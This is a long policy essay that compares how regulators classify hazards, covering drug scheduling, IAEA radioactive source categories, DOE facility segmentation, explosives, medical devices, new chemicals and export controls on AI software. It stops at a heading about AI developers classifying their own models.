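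Under the 1971 treaty, a preparation with several controlled ingredients is subject to the rules for the most strictly controlled one. A country can exempt a preparation from some controls if the risk of abuse is negligible and nobody could easily recover the drug from it.

The 1961 treaty also covers materials that people can turn into a drug, which is why coca leaf is in Schedule I. The WHO's committee found that chewing the leaf or drinking it as tea doesn't appear to pose a particularly serious risk to public health, but extracting cocaine from it is easy and profitable. By the committee's figures, a hectare of coca bushes yields about 4.2 tons of fresh leaves a year, enough to make roughly 5.3 kilograms of cocaine hydrochloride.

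**Analogues.** The United States went further with the Federal Analogue Act of 1986, under which a molecule that is on no list can count as a Schedule I drug. As most courts read the act, prosecutors must show that the molecule's structure is "substantially similar" to that of a drug in Schedule I or II. They must also show that its effect is at least substantially similar, or that the defendant claimed or intended it to be. The act covers only molecules intended for human consumption, so sellers often labelled such products as bath salts or plant food.

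The act applies as soon as a molecule exists, but nobody can be sure of the molecule's status until a court decides. Chemists have no agreed measure of "substantially similar". In *United States v. Forbes*, a 1992 case about a relative of the hallucinogen DMT, the experts disagreed about the similarity, and the judge found the act too vague to apply to that drug. In 2015 the Supreme Court held in *McFadden v. United States* that prosecutors must also prove that the defendant knew the substance was illegal or knew the features that made it an analogue. Prosecutors must prove all this again in each case, and a verdict on one molecule doesn't add it to a schedule.

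### The fentanyl family

A more precise way to cover unknown molecules is to define a whole family by structure. The DEA did this in February 2018 with a temporary order on "fentanyl-related substances", relatives of the opioid fentanyl that no schedule yet named. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Scheduling of Controlled Substances* traces the order to the same emergency power that the DEA later used for isotonitazepyne. The order could last only two years, or three at most, so Congress repeatedly extended the controls by statute. The U.S. Congress' *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025) made them permanent on 16 July 2025, more than seven years after the temporary order.

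The definition works like a set of permitted substitutions. Fentanyl has a central ring with a tail on one side, and a second ring and a small acyl group (a carbon-and-oxygen fragment) on the other. A molecule is a fentanyl-related substance if a chemist could get to it from fentanyl by making one or more of five changes:

- replacing the ring at the end of the tail with another single ring
- adding certain small groups to the tail
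- adding certain small groups to the central ring
- replacing the second ring with another single aromatic ring
- replacing the acyl group with a different one.

If each of the five changes had only ten versions, and a chemist could also leave each part alone, there would be 11⁵ − 1, or 161,050, new molecules. The real number is higher because the act sets no limit on some of the replacements, and nobody could test more than a tiny fraction of the molecules.

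Congress exempted from the family rule any substance that the Attorney General has controlled separately or that another schedule expressly lists. Sufentanil, a hospital anaesthetic that fits the structural definition, therefore stays in Schedule II, where doctors can use it. The Attorney General may publish a list of molecules that fit the definition, but a molecule doesn't have to be on the list to be controlled.

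The main objection is that structure doesn't reliably predict effect. In 1985 the DEA used emergency orders to control two close relatives of fentanyl, benzylfentanyl and thenylfentanyl. Tests then found them essentially inactive, and the orders expired the next year. Some relatives might even be useful, because a molecule that attaches to the opioid receptor without activating it can reverse an overdose, as naloxone does. Researchers need special permission to work with Schedule I substances, which makes such molecules harder to find, although the HALT Fentanyl Act simplified the procedure for some studies.

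A mistaken classification can also send someone to prison. Filter's *Trump Signs HALT Fentanyl Act Into Law*, a critical report from a drug policy magazine, warns that prosecutors will seek longer sentences in more cases and target communities of colour. It quotes Trump as promising at least ten years for anyone caught trafficking the drugs, but the ten-year minimum starts at 100 grams, with a five-year minimum from 10 grams. Those weights include anything mixed with the drug.

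Supporters of family rules reply that listing drugs one at a time lets manufacturers stay ahead of regulators. The nitazenes are good evidence for this. The DEA controlled one in August 2020, seven in April 2022, two in July 2024 and seven more in October 2025, each time after the drugs had reached the market. After the Commission's vote on isotonitazepyne, China's delegate pointed out that China had already controlled nitazenes and synthetic cannabinoids as whole classes. The American delegate complained of "pernicious profiteers" who alter molecules to get around the rules.

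A rule that controls a whole chemical family can push manufacturers into another family. Nitazenes appeared on the American market in 2019, the year after the DEA's fentanyl order and the same year that China controlled fentanyl's relatives as a class. Nitazenes have effects similar to fentanyl's, but their structure falls outside the fentanyl definition. The timing doesn't prove that the controls caused their appearance.

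The case for a family rule is strong when most tested members are dangerous and a single mistake can be fatal. Both conditions hold for drugs as potent as fentanyl. The rule would be fairer with a quick way to remove molecules that prove harmless, and with lighter penalties for untested members than for fentanyl itself. The HALT Fentanyl Act has neither, so a defendant with an inactive member of the family faces the same weight thresholds as one with a lethal member.

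### How far experts decide the outcome

The 1971 treaty divides the work between scientists and politicians. The WHO's assessment is "determinative as to medical and scientific matters", but the Commission can also weigh economic, social, legal and administrative factors. It may reject a recommendation or choose a different schedule. In an April 2026 account of that year's decisions, the WHO describes its recommendations as advice (WHO, 2026).

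The division hardly matters for new synthetic drugs. All three recommendations in March 2026 passed with no votes against. These drugs have no medical use, and no lawful industry or long-standing custom depends on them, so governments had little reason to overrule the scientists.

Coca leaf was more contentious, because many people in the Andes have used it all their lives. The WHO recommended keeping it in Schedule I, so the Commission didn't have to vote. In *Coca review denouement* (2026), the Transnational Institute, a research and advocacy group, disputes how the system handled the review. The WHO's committee considered more than the leaf's effects on the body. It feared that lighter controls would worsen a growing cocaine trade, which is a prediction about crime and policing as much as a medical finding.

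The best-known attempt to rank drugs by expert score is *Drug harms in the UK*, which David Nutt, Leslie King and Lawrence Phillips published in the medical journal the Lancet in 2010. Nutt, a psychiatrist, had chaired Britain's Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs until October 2009, when the Home Secretary dismissed him for publicly criticising government policy. Earlier that year the government had moved cannabis up from Class C to Class B against the council's advice.

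A group of experts met for a one-day workshop to score 20 drugs on 16 kinds of harm. Nine were harms to the user, such as death and dependence, and seven were harms to others, such as crime and damage to families. For each kind of harm, the most harmful drug scored 100 and the rest got a score relative to it. The group then weighted each kind of harm by its importance. A drug's overall score was the weighted average of its 16 scores, so the maximum was 100.

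| Drug | Harm to users | Harm to others | Total | British status in 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 26 | 46 | 72 | Legal |
| Heroin | 34 | 21 | 55 | Class A |
| Crack cocaine | 37 | 17 | 54 | Class A |

Tobacco scored 26 and cannabis 20, while ecstasy and LSD, both in Class A, scored 9 and 7. The scores had practically no correlation with the legal classes (0.04).

Alcohol's first place doesn't depend on the exact weights. The experts gave harm to users 46 per cent of the total weight and harm to others 54 per cent. If the relative weights within each category stayed the same, harm to users would have to count for about 69 per cent before crack overtook alcohol. But this calculation assumes the scores are right, and they came from a small group's judgment on one day.

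Critics mostly attacked the single ranking. In a 2011 article, *Basing drug scheduling decisions on scientific ranking of harmfulness*, Jonathan Caulkins, Peter Reuter and Carolyn Coulson argued that a government can't decide how to schedule drugs from one number, partly because drugs rank differently by harm per user than by harm to the whole country. Stephen Rolles and Fiona Measham objected the same year that the scores mixed a drug's effects with those of its legal status. Some of heroin's harm, for example, comes from contaminated street supplies. Nutt and his colleagues had acknowledged that legal status affects many harms and that they hadn't scored benefits.

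The criticism matters especially for new drugs. Alcohol scores so highly on harm to others partly because so many people drink. A new nitazene with a few hundred users would do little total harm to the country, even if a tiny dose could kill. Such scores are useful for reviewing the tiers of familiar drugs, but a government that relied on them for a new drug would not control it until it had spread.

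The Commission's vote on cannabis in December 2020 shows how closely governments can divide over expert advice. Cannabis was in both Schedule I and Schedule IV of the 1961 treaty. The WHO's committee recommended removing it from Schedule IV because it was less dangerous than the other drugs in that schedule and had shown some medical value. The Commission postponed the decision twice, then approved the change by 27 votes to 25, with one abstention. The change would have failed under the 1971 treaty, whose two-thirds rule would have required 36 votes. Cannabis stayed in Schedule I, so the standard controls remained. The Commission also rejected a WHO recommendation to exempt preparations of cannabidiol, a non-intoxicating component of cannabis, that contain only traces of the intoxicating one, by 43 votes to 6.

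## Radioactive material: how unlike hazards are put on one scale

Hospitals use radioactive sources, usually small sealed capsules of radioactive material, to treat tumours, and factories use them to inspect welds. Regulators sort these sources into five categories, mainly by the ratio of the amount of material in a source to the amount that could kill or permanently injure someone.

Physicists measure a source's activity in becquerels, or decays per second. A trillion becquerels is a terabecquerel (TBq). Activity is a poor way to compare the danger of different substances because a decay in one can do far more damage than a decay in another. Cobalt-60 gives off gamma rays, which pass through the body. Tritium, a form of hydrogen, gives off electrons too weak to get through skin. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets nuclear safety standards, considers 0.03 TBq of cobalt-60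 dangerous. Its figure for tritium is 2,000 TBq, nearly 70,000 times as much. A single limit in becquerels would be far too lax for cobalt-60 or far too strict for tritium.

The danger also depends on whether the material stays in its capsule. Polonium-210 gives off alpha particles, which the outer layer of skin can stop. An intact capsule would have to hold about 8,000 TBq to cause severe injury, but 0.06 TBq would be enough if a fire spread the polonium through the air and people breathed it in.

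### The A/D ratio

*Categorization of Radioactive Sources*, a 2005 IAEA safety guide also known as RS-G-1.9, puts different sources on one scale by dividing each source's activity, A, by a dangerous quantity, D, which differs by substance. D is the activity that could cause death or a permanent injury that reduces quality of life if the source is not under control. A and D are both measured in terabecquerels, so A/D has no units.

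| Category | A/D | Danger from being close to the unshielded source | Typical uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 or more | Probably fatal within minutes to an hour | Sterilising food and medical equipment |
| 2 | 10 to under 1,000 | Could be fatal within hours to days | Inspecting welds |
| 3 | 1 to under 10 | Could be fatal within days to weeks, but unlikely | High-activity industrial gauges |
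| 4 | 0.01 to under 1 | Permanent injury very unlikely | Bone density scanners |
| 5 | Under 0.01, but above the amount exempt from regulation | No permanent injury | Some implants for treating cancer |

Suppose a company has a cobalt-60 source and a caesium-137 source, each with an activity of 0.06 TBq. D is 0.03 TBq for cobalt-60 and 0.1 TBq for caesium-137. The cobalt source has an A/D of 0.06 ÷ 0.03 = 2, which puts it in category 3. The caesium source has an A/D of 0.06 ÷ 0.1 = 0.6, which puts it in category 4, even though the same number of atoms decay each second in both sources.

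If the company keeps several sources in one room, the regulator can add up their ratios:

Total A/D = A₁/D₁ + A₂/D₂ + A₃/D₃ + …

Four of the cobalt sources and five of the caesium sources have a total A/D of (4 × 2) + (5 × 0.6) = 11. The storeroom is therefore in category 2, even though no single source in it is more hazardous than category 3.

This sum tends to overstate the danger when the substances are dangerous in different ways. Half a dangerous quantity of polonium and half a dangerous quantity of cobalt add up to 1, but the polonium is dangerous when inhaled and the cobalt when carried around, so a single accident might not cause a severe injury. The IAEA lets regulators decide when to count sources together, and notes that sources stored together during manufacture may pose different problems from sources in use together.

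The A/D ratio also provides a default rule for new sources. An earlier IAEA system assigned a limited range of uses to three categories, but the IAEA found several limitations in it and replaced it with the numerical ranking. The current guide still lists common uses with a recommended category for each. If a source's use isn't on the list, the regulator calculates A/D and compares the source with similar ones. If nobody knows what a source is for, as can happen when it crosses a border, A/D may be enough to classify it. The regulator can change the category later.

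### How the IAEA calculates D

The IAEA's *Dangerous quantities of radioactive material (D-values)* (2006) sets out the method. The agency's experts first chose which injuries to count. They then estimated the radiation dose at which each begins and imagined six ways someone might receive that dose.

| Scenario | What the IAEA assumes |
|---|---|
| Pocket | Someone carries the unshielded source for 10 hours |
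| Room | Someone stays about a metre from it for 100 hours |
| Inhalation | Someone breathes in one part in 10,000 of the material after a fire or explosion |
| Ingestion | Someone swallows one part in 100,000 |
| Skin contamination | 1 per cent of the material leaks over a square metre, and some of it stays on someone's skin for 5 hours |
| Immersion | A radioactive gas fills a room, and someone stays there for half an hour |

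For each scenario, the experts calculated how much of the substance would deliver the harmful dose. For the pocket scenario, the calculation is:

Dangerous activity = harmful dose ÷ (hours of exposure × dose per hour from 1 TBq)

For a source carried in a pocket, the harmful dose to nearby tissue is 25 gray, where a gray is one joule of absorbed energy per kilogram. If 1 TBq of a substance delivered 50 gray an hour to that tissue, its dangerous activity for 10 hours of exposure would be 25 ÷ (10 × 50) = 0.05 TBq.

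D is the lowest result from all the scenarios that apply. For cobalt-60, the lowest result is 0.03 TBq if the capsule stays intact and 30 TBq if the material spreads, so D is 0.03 TBq. The pocket scenario determines D for 266 of the 369 substances the IAEA analysed. For nine others, the limit is the amount that could start a nuclear chain reaction. For 15, D is unlimited because no realistic amount would cause the injuries.

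Some radioactive sources can become more hazardous as they age because they decay into more dangerous substances. Plutonium-241, for example, turns into americium-241. The IAEA calculates D for the most dangerous mixture that will exist in the source's first ten years, but expresses it as the activity on the day of manufacture. A manufacturer can therefore classify a new source without waiting for it to age.

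### The judgements behind D

D depends on which harms the experts decided to count. They included only injuries that appear above a certain dose and get worse as the dose rises, such as radiation sickness and severe burns. They left out cancer, whose probability rises with dose. The IAEA argues that sources in higher categories will generally pose a higher cancer risk anyway, and that the immediate injuries would overshadow it in the short term. This argument is reasonable for ranking two sources of the same substance but weaker for different substances, since two sources with the same A/D could still cause different numbers of cancers.

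The experts also excluded some harm to unborn children. Counting it would have made D about ten times lower for intact sources and moved the 0.06 TBq caesium source from category 4 to category 3. The IAEA considered such cases too rare to set the limits for everyone. It also excluded deliberate swallowing, so poisoning with less than a dangerous quantity could be fatal.

The scenarios involve judgement too. The inhalation figure assumes that a tenth of the material becomes breathable dust and that someone inhales a thousandth of that dust. The IAEA considers a millionth more reasonable for a person standing 100 metres from an outdoor fire. The ingestion figure comes largely from an accident in Goiânia, Brazil, where people dismantled a stolen caesium source of 51 TBq and one child swallowed about 0.001 TBq.

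The IAEA estimates that its results "could easily vary by a factor of ten or more". Categories 2 and 4 each span a factor of 100, and category 3 a factor of ten, so a tenfold error in D would move a source by one category at most. The IAEA advises regulators not to subdivide the categories because that would imply more precision than the evidence supports.

As a check, the IAEA calculated many of the values by two methods. The first relied on existing guidance and expert judgement, and the second on a newer model of how the risk of injury rises with dose. The results for intact sources were close. For material that spreads, the IAEA reports that the first method never gave a value more than five times lower than the second, but its table has exceptions. For carbon-14, for example, the first method gave 50 TBq and the second gave 900 TBq. The IAEA recommends the lower value, which is the more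 cautious of the two.

Accidents are a better test. In Lilo, Georgia, a caesium source with an A/D of between 1.2 and 1.6 caused severe injuries, as expected from the definition of D. In the IAEA's table of accidents with lost or stolen sources, every death involved an A/D of at least 12. But a patient died after an iridium source with an A/D of about 1.6 stayed in her body for four days, a situation that none of the six scenarios covers.

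The number of victims depends on who finds a source and how long they keep it, so A/D doesn't predict how many people will die. An iridium source with an A/D of about 14 killed eight people, who may have spent months in the same room as it. A cobalt source in Istanbul with an A/D of nearly 800 caused severe injuries but no deaths.

### Where judgement overrides the ratio

Only two of the four boundaries between categories are based directly on the injuries a source can cause. A source is defined as dangerous once its A/D reaches 1, and at an A/D of 10 it can be life-threatening in a fairly short time. The IAEA added the boundary at 1,000 because very powerful sources would otherwise have shared a category with much weaker ones used in cancer treatment. It set the boundary at 0.01 using experience and professional judgement.

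The experts then moved some sources to a different category because of how people use them. Some generators that turn the heat from radioactive decay into electricity have an A/D low enough for category 2, but the IAEA put all such generators in category 1 because they often stand unsupervised in remote places. It also moved some weld-inspection sources containing ytterbium-169 up from category 3 to category 2 because inspection sources have caused many accidents.

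These adjustments make the final category partly a risk tier. A/D measures the hazard, and the experts then adjust the category for supervision, mobility and past accidents. Keeping the two steps separate lets anyone check the arithmetic and see where the experts departed from it.

### Dividing a nuclear facility into segments

The US Department of Energy (DOE) uses the IAEA's categories for individual sealed sources, according to DOE's *Categorization of Radioactive Sealed Sources*. It has a separate standard, DOE-STD-1027, for its nuclear facilities. An American proposal would model hazard levels for AI on that standard.

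The standard sorts facilities into three hazard categories by how far from an accident the consequences could be significant: beyond the site for category 1, on the site for category 2, and only near the accident for category 3. Facilities in any of these categories need a formal safety analysis, but those below category 3 don't. Analysts estimating the consequences can't assume that safety systems such as ventilation filters or sprinklers will work.

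DOE publishes a threshold quantity of each radioactive substance for category 2 and a lower one for category 3. These differ from the IAEA's D-values because DOE is concerned with accidents at a facility and the IAEA with sources that nobody controls. But the arithmetic is the same. The operator divides the amount of each substance present by its threshold quantity, then adds up the results to get the "sum of fractions". If the sum for the category 3 thresholds is 1 or more, the facility is at least in category 3. The operator then repeats the calculation with the category 2 thresholds. Category 1 is mainly for large reactors, and DOE doesn't assign it by adding up fractions.

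Much then depends on what counts as one facility. Suppose a building has two laboratories with the following amounts, as fractions of the category 3 thresholds:

| | Laboratory A | Laboratory B | Whole building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobalt-60 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Caesium-137 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Plutonium-239 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Sum of fractions | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Result | Below category 3 | Below category 3 | Category 3 |

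The building is in category 3 as a single facility. If its two laboratories are treated as separate segments, both fall below category 3 and neither needs the formal safety analysis, even though the material in the building is the same.

DOE allows this division only if the segments are independent. The operator has to show that material from one can't come together with material from the other, and that a single event, such as a fire or an earthquake, can't cause a harmful release from both. Shared ventilation or pipework can be enough to rule out a division. It makes sense to put the burden of proof on the operator, who saves money if the division is allowed.

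When the laboratories really are independent, segmentation fairly reflects the worst single accident, since a fire in one laboratory can release only the material in that laboratory. It reflects the site's total risk less fully, because an operator could build ten independent laboratories, each just below the category 3 threshold, and have roughly ten times the chance of an accident as with one.

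### Why a common unit was possible

A/D depends on three conditions, the first of which is that the physics is well understood. Physicists know what radiation each substance gives off and can calculate the dose it delivers at a given distance. The IAEA could therefore set D for hundreds of substances, although only a few of them have caused a serious accident. Doses to the same tissue also build up fairly predictably, so it makes sense to add the ratios together.

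A manufacturer can measure the activity of a radioactive source before selling it, and a regulator can check the figure. Both can do this without knowing who will buy the source.

**Governments could agree on the harm.** Death and permanent injury are serious in every country. Clean-up costs vary between countries, and the IAEA left out wider economic and social damage because nobody had a method for comparing it internationally. This condition was the least scientific of the three, and it limits what governments can learn from the categories. If someone blew up a large category 1 source, the immediate radiation injuries might be few, but the authorities could have to decontaminate a square kilometre or more, at a cost that A/D leaves out.

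## Explosives, chemicals and medical devices: what applies before classification

A regulator can usually classify a new radioactive source by measuring its activity and dividing by its D-value. Explosives, chemicals and medical devices often take weeks or years of testing to classify, so lawmakers have to decide what their makers may do in the meantime. They have written at least five default rules.

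| Default rule | Example | Who bears the cost of delay | Who has a reason to supply evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barred until classified | New explosives | The manufacturer, who can't ship | The manufacturer |
| Tentative tier | Samples on their way to a laboratory | The sender, who has to use stronger packaging and small quantities | The sender |
| Strictest tier | New medical devices in the United States | The manufacturer, and patients the device might help | The manufacturer |
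| Free after a deadline | New chemicals in the United States before 2016 | Workers and the public, if the chemical is harmful | Mainly the regulator |
| Temporary tier that expires | New technologies under US export control | Exporters at first, then the public if a needed control lapses | The regulator, and exporters who want lighter controls |

### New explosives and untested samples

Most countries base their rules for carrying dangerous goods on the United Nations Model Regulations (2019). Explosives make up Class 1, which has six divisions. Division 1.1 is for explosives that can go off almost all at once, and Division 1.4 is for those that present only a small hazard. Nobody may offer an explosive for transport until it has been classified, unless the regulations list it by name. Testers first check whether it is too sensitive to transport, then choose a division.

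A new design or a new package can also count as a new product. According to the regulations, a fairly minor change to the packaging can turn a lesser hazard into a risk of mass explosion. An explosive's class therefore applies to the explosive and its packaging together, much as an AI model's test score applies to the model and its harness.

The American rule, in *New explosives* on the eCFR (the government's online text of federal regulations), defines new explosives more broadly. An explosive is new if its producer has never made it before, even if another company has made it for decades. It is also new if the producer changes the recipe, design or process in a way that alters any of its properties. The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), which enforces the rule, said in a letter answering a company's questions that even protective clothing contaminated with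 traces of explosive counts as a new explosive.

The manufacturer must find an examiner with at least ten years' experience who neither makes nor sells explosives and doesn't depend financially on anyone who does. The examiner recommends a division, and PHMSA approves it. The manufacturer still has a strong reason to get the tests done, but someone with no stake in the result carries them out.

A complete ban on moving unclassified substances would stop them from reaching a laboratory, so the Model Regulations have a separate rule for samples. Suppose a chemist makes a new solvent that is probably flammable, but doesn't know how easily it ignites. She tentatively classes it as a flammable liquid, based on what she knows and the official criteria. She must then use the most severe packing group possible within that class, where group I is for high danger and group III for low. She adds the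 word "sample" to the shipping name, puts no more than 2.5 kilograms in each package, and packs nothing else with it.

The sample rule is strict about how dangerous the substance is within its class, but it relies on the sender to choose the right class. The weight limit reduces the harm if she chooses wrongly. The rule also excludes anything she believes to be explosive, infectious or radioactive, since even a small package of it could do serious damage.

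American law has two exceptions for new explosives. A producer can send a sample to an examiner by road, rail or sea once the testing agency has given it a tentative class in writing. The owner can also drive an unexamined explosive to a testing range if they treat it as Division 1.1 and have a second qualified person in the vehicle. Neither exception lets the owner sell the explosive, so the owner still has a reason to finish the tests.

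Regulators can loosen a ban once they know a family of products well, as they did for cone fountains, fireworks that stand on the ground and throw up sparks. An American manufacturer used to need a review by PHMSA or a private certification agency for each application. Since 2 July, under PHMSA's *Hazardous Materials Streamlining Requirements for the Approval of Certain Energetic Materials* (2026), makers of 17 kinds of ground firework can instead enter the construction and ingredients in an online form. A program compares the entries with an industry standard and issues a certificate. PHMSA relied on 30 years of experience with these classifications, and it expects to save 846 hours of staff time a year. Fireworks that combine several devices still need a full review.

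The program checks what the manufacturer enters, which may not match the firework. The American Fireworks Standards Laboratory, an independent testing body, told PHMSA that importers were already bringing in fireworks that differed materially from the approved designs, and asked for audits of the products themselves. PHMSA promised to consider this when planning inspections but treated the request as outside the scope of the new rule. Such mismatches are probably tolerable for a small ground firework, but someone would need to test a product that could kill many people.

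American regulators have also decided that some combinations don't need a new classification. An older rule, the Research and Special Programs Administration's *Air Bag Inflators and Air Bag Modules for Passive Restraint Systems*, ended separate approval for air bag modules that contain an approved inflator. This is sensible when the inflator is the main hazard and the module does little to change it, but it would be a bad rule for two chemicals that react with each other.

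### Medical devices: the strictest class by default

American law sorts medical devices into three classes. Class I devices, such as bandages, need only follow general rules, like those on manufacturing quality. Class II devices, such as infusion pumps, must also meet special controls written for their type. Class III devices, such as artificial hearts, generally need premarket approval, which usually requires clinical trials.

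Any device of a type that was not on the market before 28 May 1976 automatically goes into class III, whatever it does. A new kind of bandage therefore starts in the same class as an artificial heart. Its manufacturer can seek premarket approval or use one of two routes out of class III.

**Substantial equivalence** is the usual way to get a new device classified. The manufacturer shows the FDA that the device has the same intended use as a predicate, an older device already lawfully on sale. The technology must also be the same. If it differs, the manufacturer must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and that the differences don't raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. If the FDA agrees, the new device goes into the predicate's class. The FDA aims to decide within 90 days of review time, and it clears roughly 3,000 devices a year this way.

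**De Novo classification** is for devices that have no suitable predicate but don't need the controls of class III. Congress created it in 1997 so that FDA and industry wouldn't have to spend resources on full approval for devices that lighter controls could make safe. FDA's *Device Classification Under Section 513(f)(2)(De Novo)* explains that manufacturers could at first request it only within 30 days of being denied equivalence. Since 2012 they have been able to request it without first applying for equivalence.

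By law, the FDA has 120 days to decide a De Novo request (FDA, *De Novo Classification Process*, 2021). The target it has agreed with industry is looser, at 150 days for 70 per cent of requests (MedDeviceGuide, *FDA De Novo Classification Guide*). According to the trade association AdvaMed (2021), the 150 days exclude the time the company takes to answer the agency's questions, which can be up to 180 days. A request decided on target can therefore take 330 days. The fee was more than $162,000 in the 2025 fiscal year (Johner Institute, *De Novo Program of the FDA*).

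If the FDA misses its deadline, the device stays in class III. The delay mostly hurts the manufacturer and any patients who would have benefited from the device, so the manufacturer has a strong reason to send complete evidence the first time.

IDx-DR, a program that examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes, went through De Novo in 2018. It tells a clinic whether to refer the patient, without an eye doctor reading the images. No earlier device did this, so it had no predicate. The company tested it on 900 patients at ten primary care clinics. It correctly identified 87.4 per cent of patients who had more than mild disease and 89.5 per cent of those who didn't. The FDA put it in class II that April, with special controls that require later devices of the type to have clinical performance data. Manufacturers also have to work out in advance how large a technical change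 must be before it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

IDx-DR then became a predicate, and in 2020 the FDA cleared EyeArt, a rival program, as substantially equivalent to it. The first company had paid for the new classification and its competitor could use it, which gives companies some reason to let someone else go first. But the special controls still required the competitor to submit its own trial data.

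### Long chains of equivalence

A device cleared by equivalence can serve as the predicate for the next one, so small differences can add up. Suppose each new implant is 2 per cent more likely to fail than its predicate, too little for a reviewer to notice. If reviewers compare each implant only with its predicate, every comparison can be reasonable, yet after 20 steps the failure rate is 1.02²⁰, or about 1.49, times the original rate.

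Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg traced one such chain in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip* (2013). DePuy's ASR XL, an all-metal hip replacement, reached the American market without a clinical trial. Its chain of predecessors included about 95 devices over more than five decades, among them designs surgeons had abandoned because they failed too often. DePuy recalled the hip in 2010, after British data showed that about 13 per cent of patients needed another operation within five years.

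Surgical mesh for pelvic organ prolapse has a similar history. *Trials of transvaginal mesh devices for pelvic organ prolapse* (Heneghan et al., 2017) traced 61 devices back to two, from 1985 and 1996. The FDA moved mesh for this use up to class III in 2016. In 2019, after surgeons had been implanting it for years, the FDA ordered the remaining manufacturers to stop selling it.

Researchers chose these cases because something had gone wrong, so they can't show how often chains fail. In a broader study published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023, Kushal Kadakia and colleagues found that devices whose predicates had been through the most serious type of recall were about six times as likely to have such a recall themselves. Some of that difference may reflect the kind of device, since a ventilator is more likely than a thermometer to have a dangerous fault, regardless of their predicates.

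In 2011 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, recommended replacing the equivalence route because it compares devices instead of establishing that they are safe and effective. The committee did not believe that unsafe devices had caused a public health crisis. Both judgements seem right. Equivalence is quick and usually good enough for a minor variation on a device with a good record. The route would be safer if the FDA refused comparisons with devices that had failed in use, and if it periodically compared the newest device in a chain with the original.

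### New chemicals: approval by silence

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 had a much more permissive default. A company that wanted to make a new industrial chemical had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days beforehand, and the EPA could extend this period to 180 days. If the EPA did nothing in that time, the company could start making the chemical.

The company had to hand over any safety data it already had, but it didn't have to produce any. Testing could reveal a problem and lead to restrictions, while a company that ran no tests could wait for the review period to end. In *Chemical Regulation* (2005), the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported that only about 15 per cent of notices included health or safety test data. The EPA mostly had to predict a chemical's effects from those of similar chemicals. To demand tests, it generally had to show first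 that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that many people would be exposed to it, which was hard without tests.

The EPA did act to reduce the risks of some new chemicals, about one in ten by GAO's figures. One was GenX, which DuPont developed to replace PFOA, a long-lasting chemical used to make non-stick coatings. DuPont notified the EPA in 2008. The agency suspected from the chemical structure that GenX might also persist in the environment and be toxic. In January 2009 it issued an order, with DuPont's consent, that allowed production as long as DuPont captured or destroyed 99 per cent of emissions and carried out more tests.

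The regulator acted before the deadline, but its order covered only the GenX that DuPont made on purpose. A DuPont plant in North Carolina had been releasing the same compound since about 1980 as a by-product of another process, which the order did not cover. People downstream learned in 2017 that it was in their drinking water.

**In June 2016, the Lautenberg Act ended the rule that treated the EPA's silence as approval.** A company now has to wait for the EPA's decision before it can start making a new chemical. It can start if the EPA finds that the chemical is unlikely to pose an unreasonable risk. If the chemical may pose such a risk, or the EPA has too little information to judge, the agency must issue an order restricting it, which can also require tests. If the EPA misses its 90-day deadline, it has to refund the company's fee, but the company still has to wait for a decision.

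Delays grew at once. The EPA usually had about 300 notices under review, but by January 2017 it had more than 600. That August, the agency announced that it had cleared the backlog, yet reviews stayed slow. GAO found in *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) that the EPA had completed fewer than one in ten reviews within 90 days between 2017 and 2022, and blamed this partly on poor workforce planning. Congress had changed the default and greatly increased the number of decisions the EPA had to make, without making sure it had enough staff.

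A simple calculation shows when the extra waiting is worthwhile. Suppose each month on the market brings a net benefit of $100,000 if a chemical is safe and a net loss of $10 million if it is harmful. If *p* is the probability that it is harmful, waiting is better whenever

*p* × $10 million > (1 − *p*) × $100,000

This holds when *p* is above about 1 per cent. For a close relative of a well-studied harmless chemical, *p* may be lower and a short deadline makes sense. For a chemical with an unfamiliar structure, the regulator can't be confident that *p* is that low, so the company should have to wait.

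The calculation leaves out what customers use in the meantime. Chemical companies complain that slow reviews keep older and sometimes more harmful products in use, because a chemical already on the market can stay there while its replacement waits. The objection is strong when the new chemical is a safer substitute. Reviewing such substitutes first answers it, and also gives companies a reason to supply evidence that their products are safer.

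### Export controls: a temporary class that expires

Most American software can be exported to most countries without a licence unless it is on a government control list. Adding an entry to the list can take years, particularly when the government wants other countries to adopt the same control. In 2012 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the list, created a holding class called the 0Y521 series for items that warrant control but have no entry yet. The Y is a placeholder for the letter that shows the type of item, so software goes into 0D521.

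In January 2020, the bureau used the series for a kind of AI software (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery*, 2020). The software trains a neural network to find objects, such as vehicles or houses, in satellite and aerial images. Before using the holding class, the Commerce Department needed the Defense and State Departments to agree. It also had to determine that the software warranted control because it might provide "a significant military or intelligence advantage" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2020).

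The control took effect on the day it was published, and the bureau invited comments afterwards. From that day, exporters needed a licence for every country except Canada, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Amends Regulations Governing Export and Reexport of Geospatial Imaging Software* (2020). The emergency route for drugs is much slower, because the DEA has to give 30 days' notice.

The entry covered only software that was specially designed to train one type of neural network and had all the features on a list, according to Mondaq, a legal news service. One feature was a graphical interface for picking out examples of the object to look for, so a program that trained the same network from typed commands would fall outside the entry. The narrow wording meant that most mapping companies didn't need licences, but it also made the control easy to avoid by redesigning the software.

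An item stays in the holding class for a year. The control then lapses unless the bureau extends it or moves the item to a permanent entry. The bureau extended the geospatial entry in January 2021, as the trade lawyer Stuart Seidel reported, and again a year later. The regulations normally allow only two extensions, and only if the United States has proposed the control to the relevant group of exporting countries. Any further extension requires a senior Commerce official to determine that it serves national security or foreign policy.

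The expiry date puts the burden on the government, because the control ends if officials do nothing. An exporter doesn't have to prove its software harmless to escape the control, which is fair to a company that had no warning. But if the software is dangerous and officials are slow, the control ends just when more people have probably learned to build it. Requiring a proposal to other countries is a good safeguard against idle renewals, since officials have to make a case that foreign experts will examine. It doesn't guarantee an early decision, and the geospatial software was still in its one-year class two years after the bureau put it there.

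## OpenAI and Anthropic: how developers classify their own models

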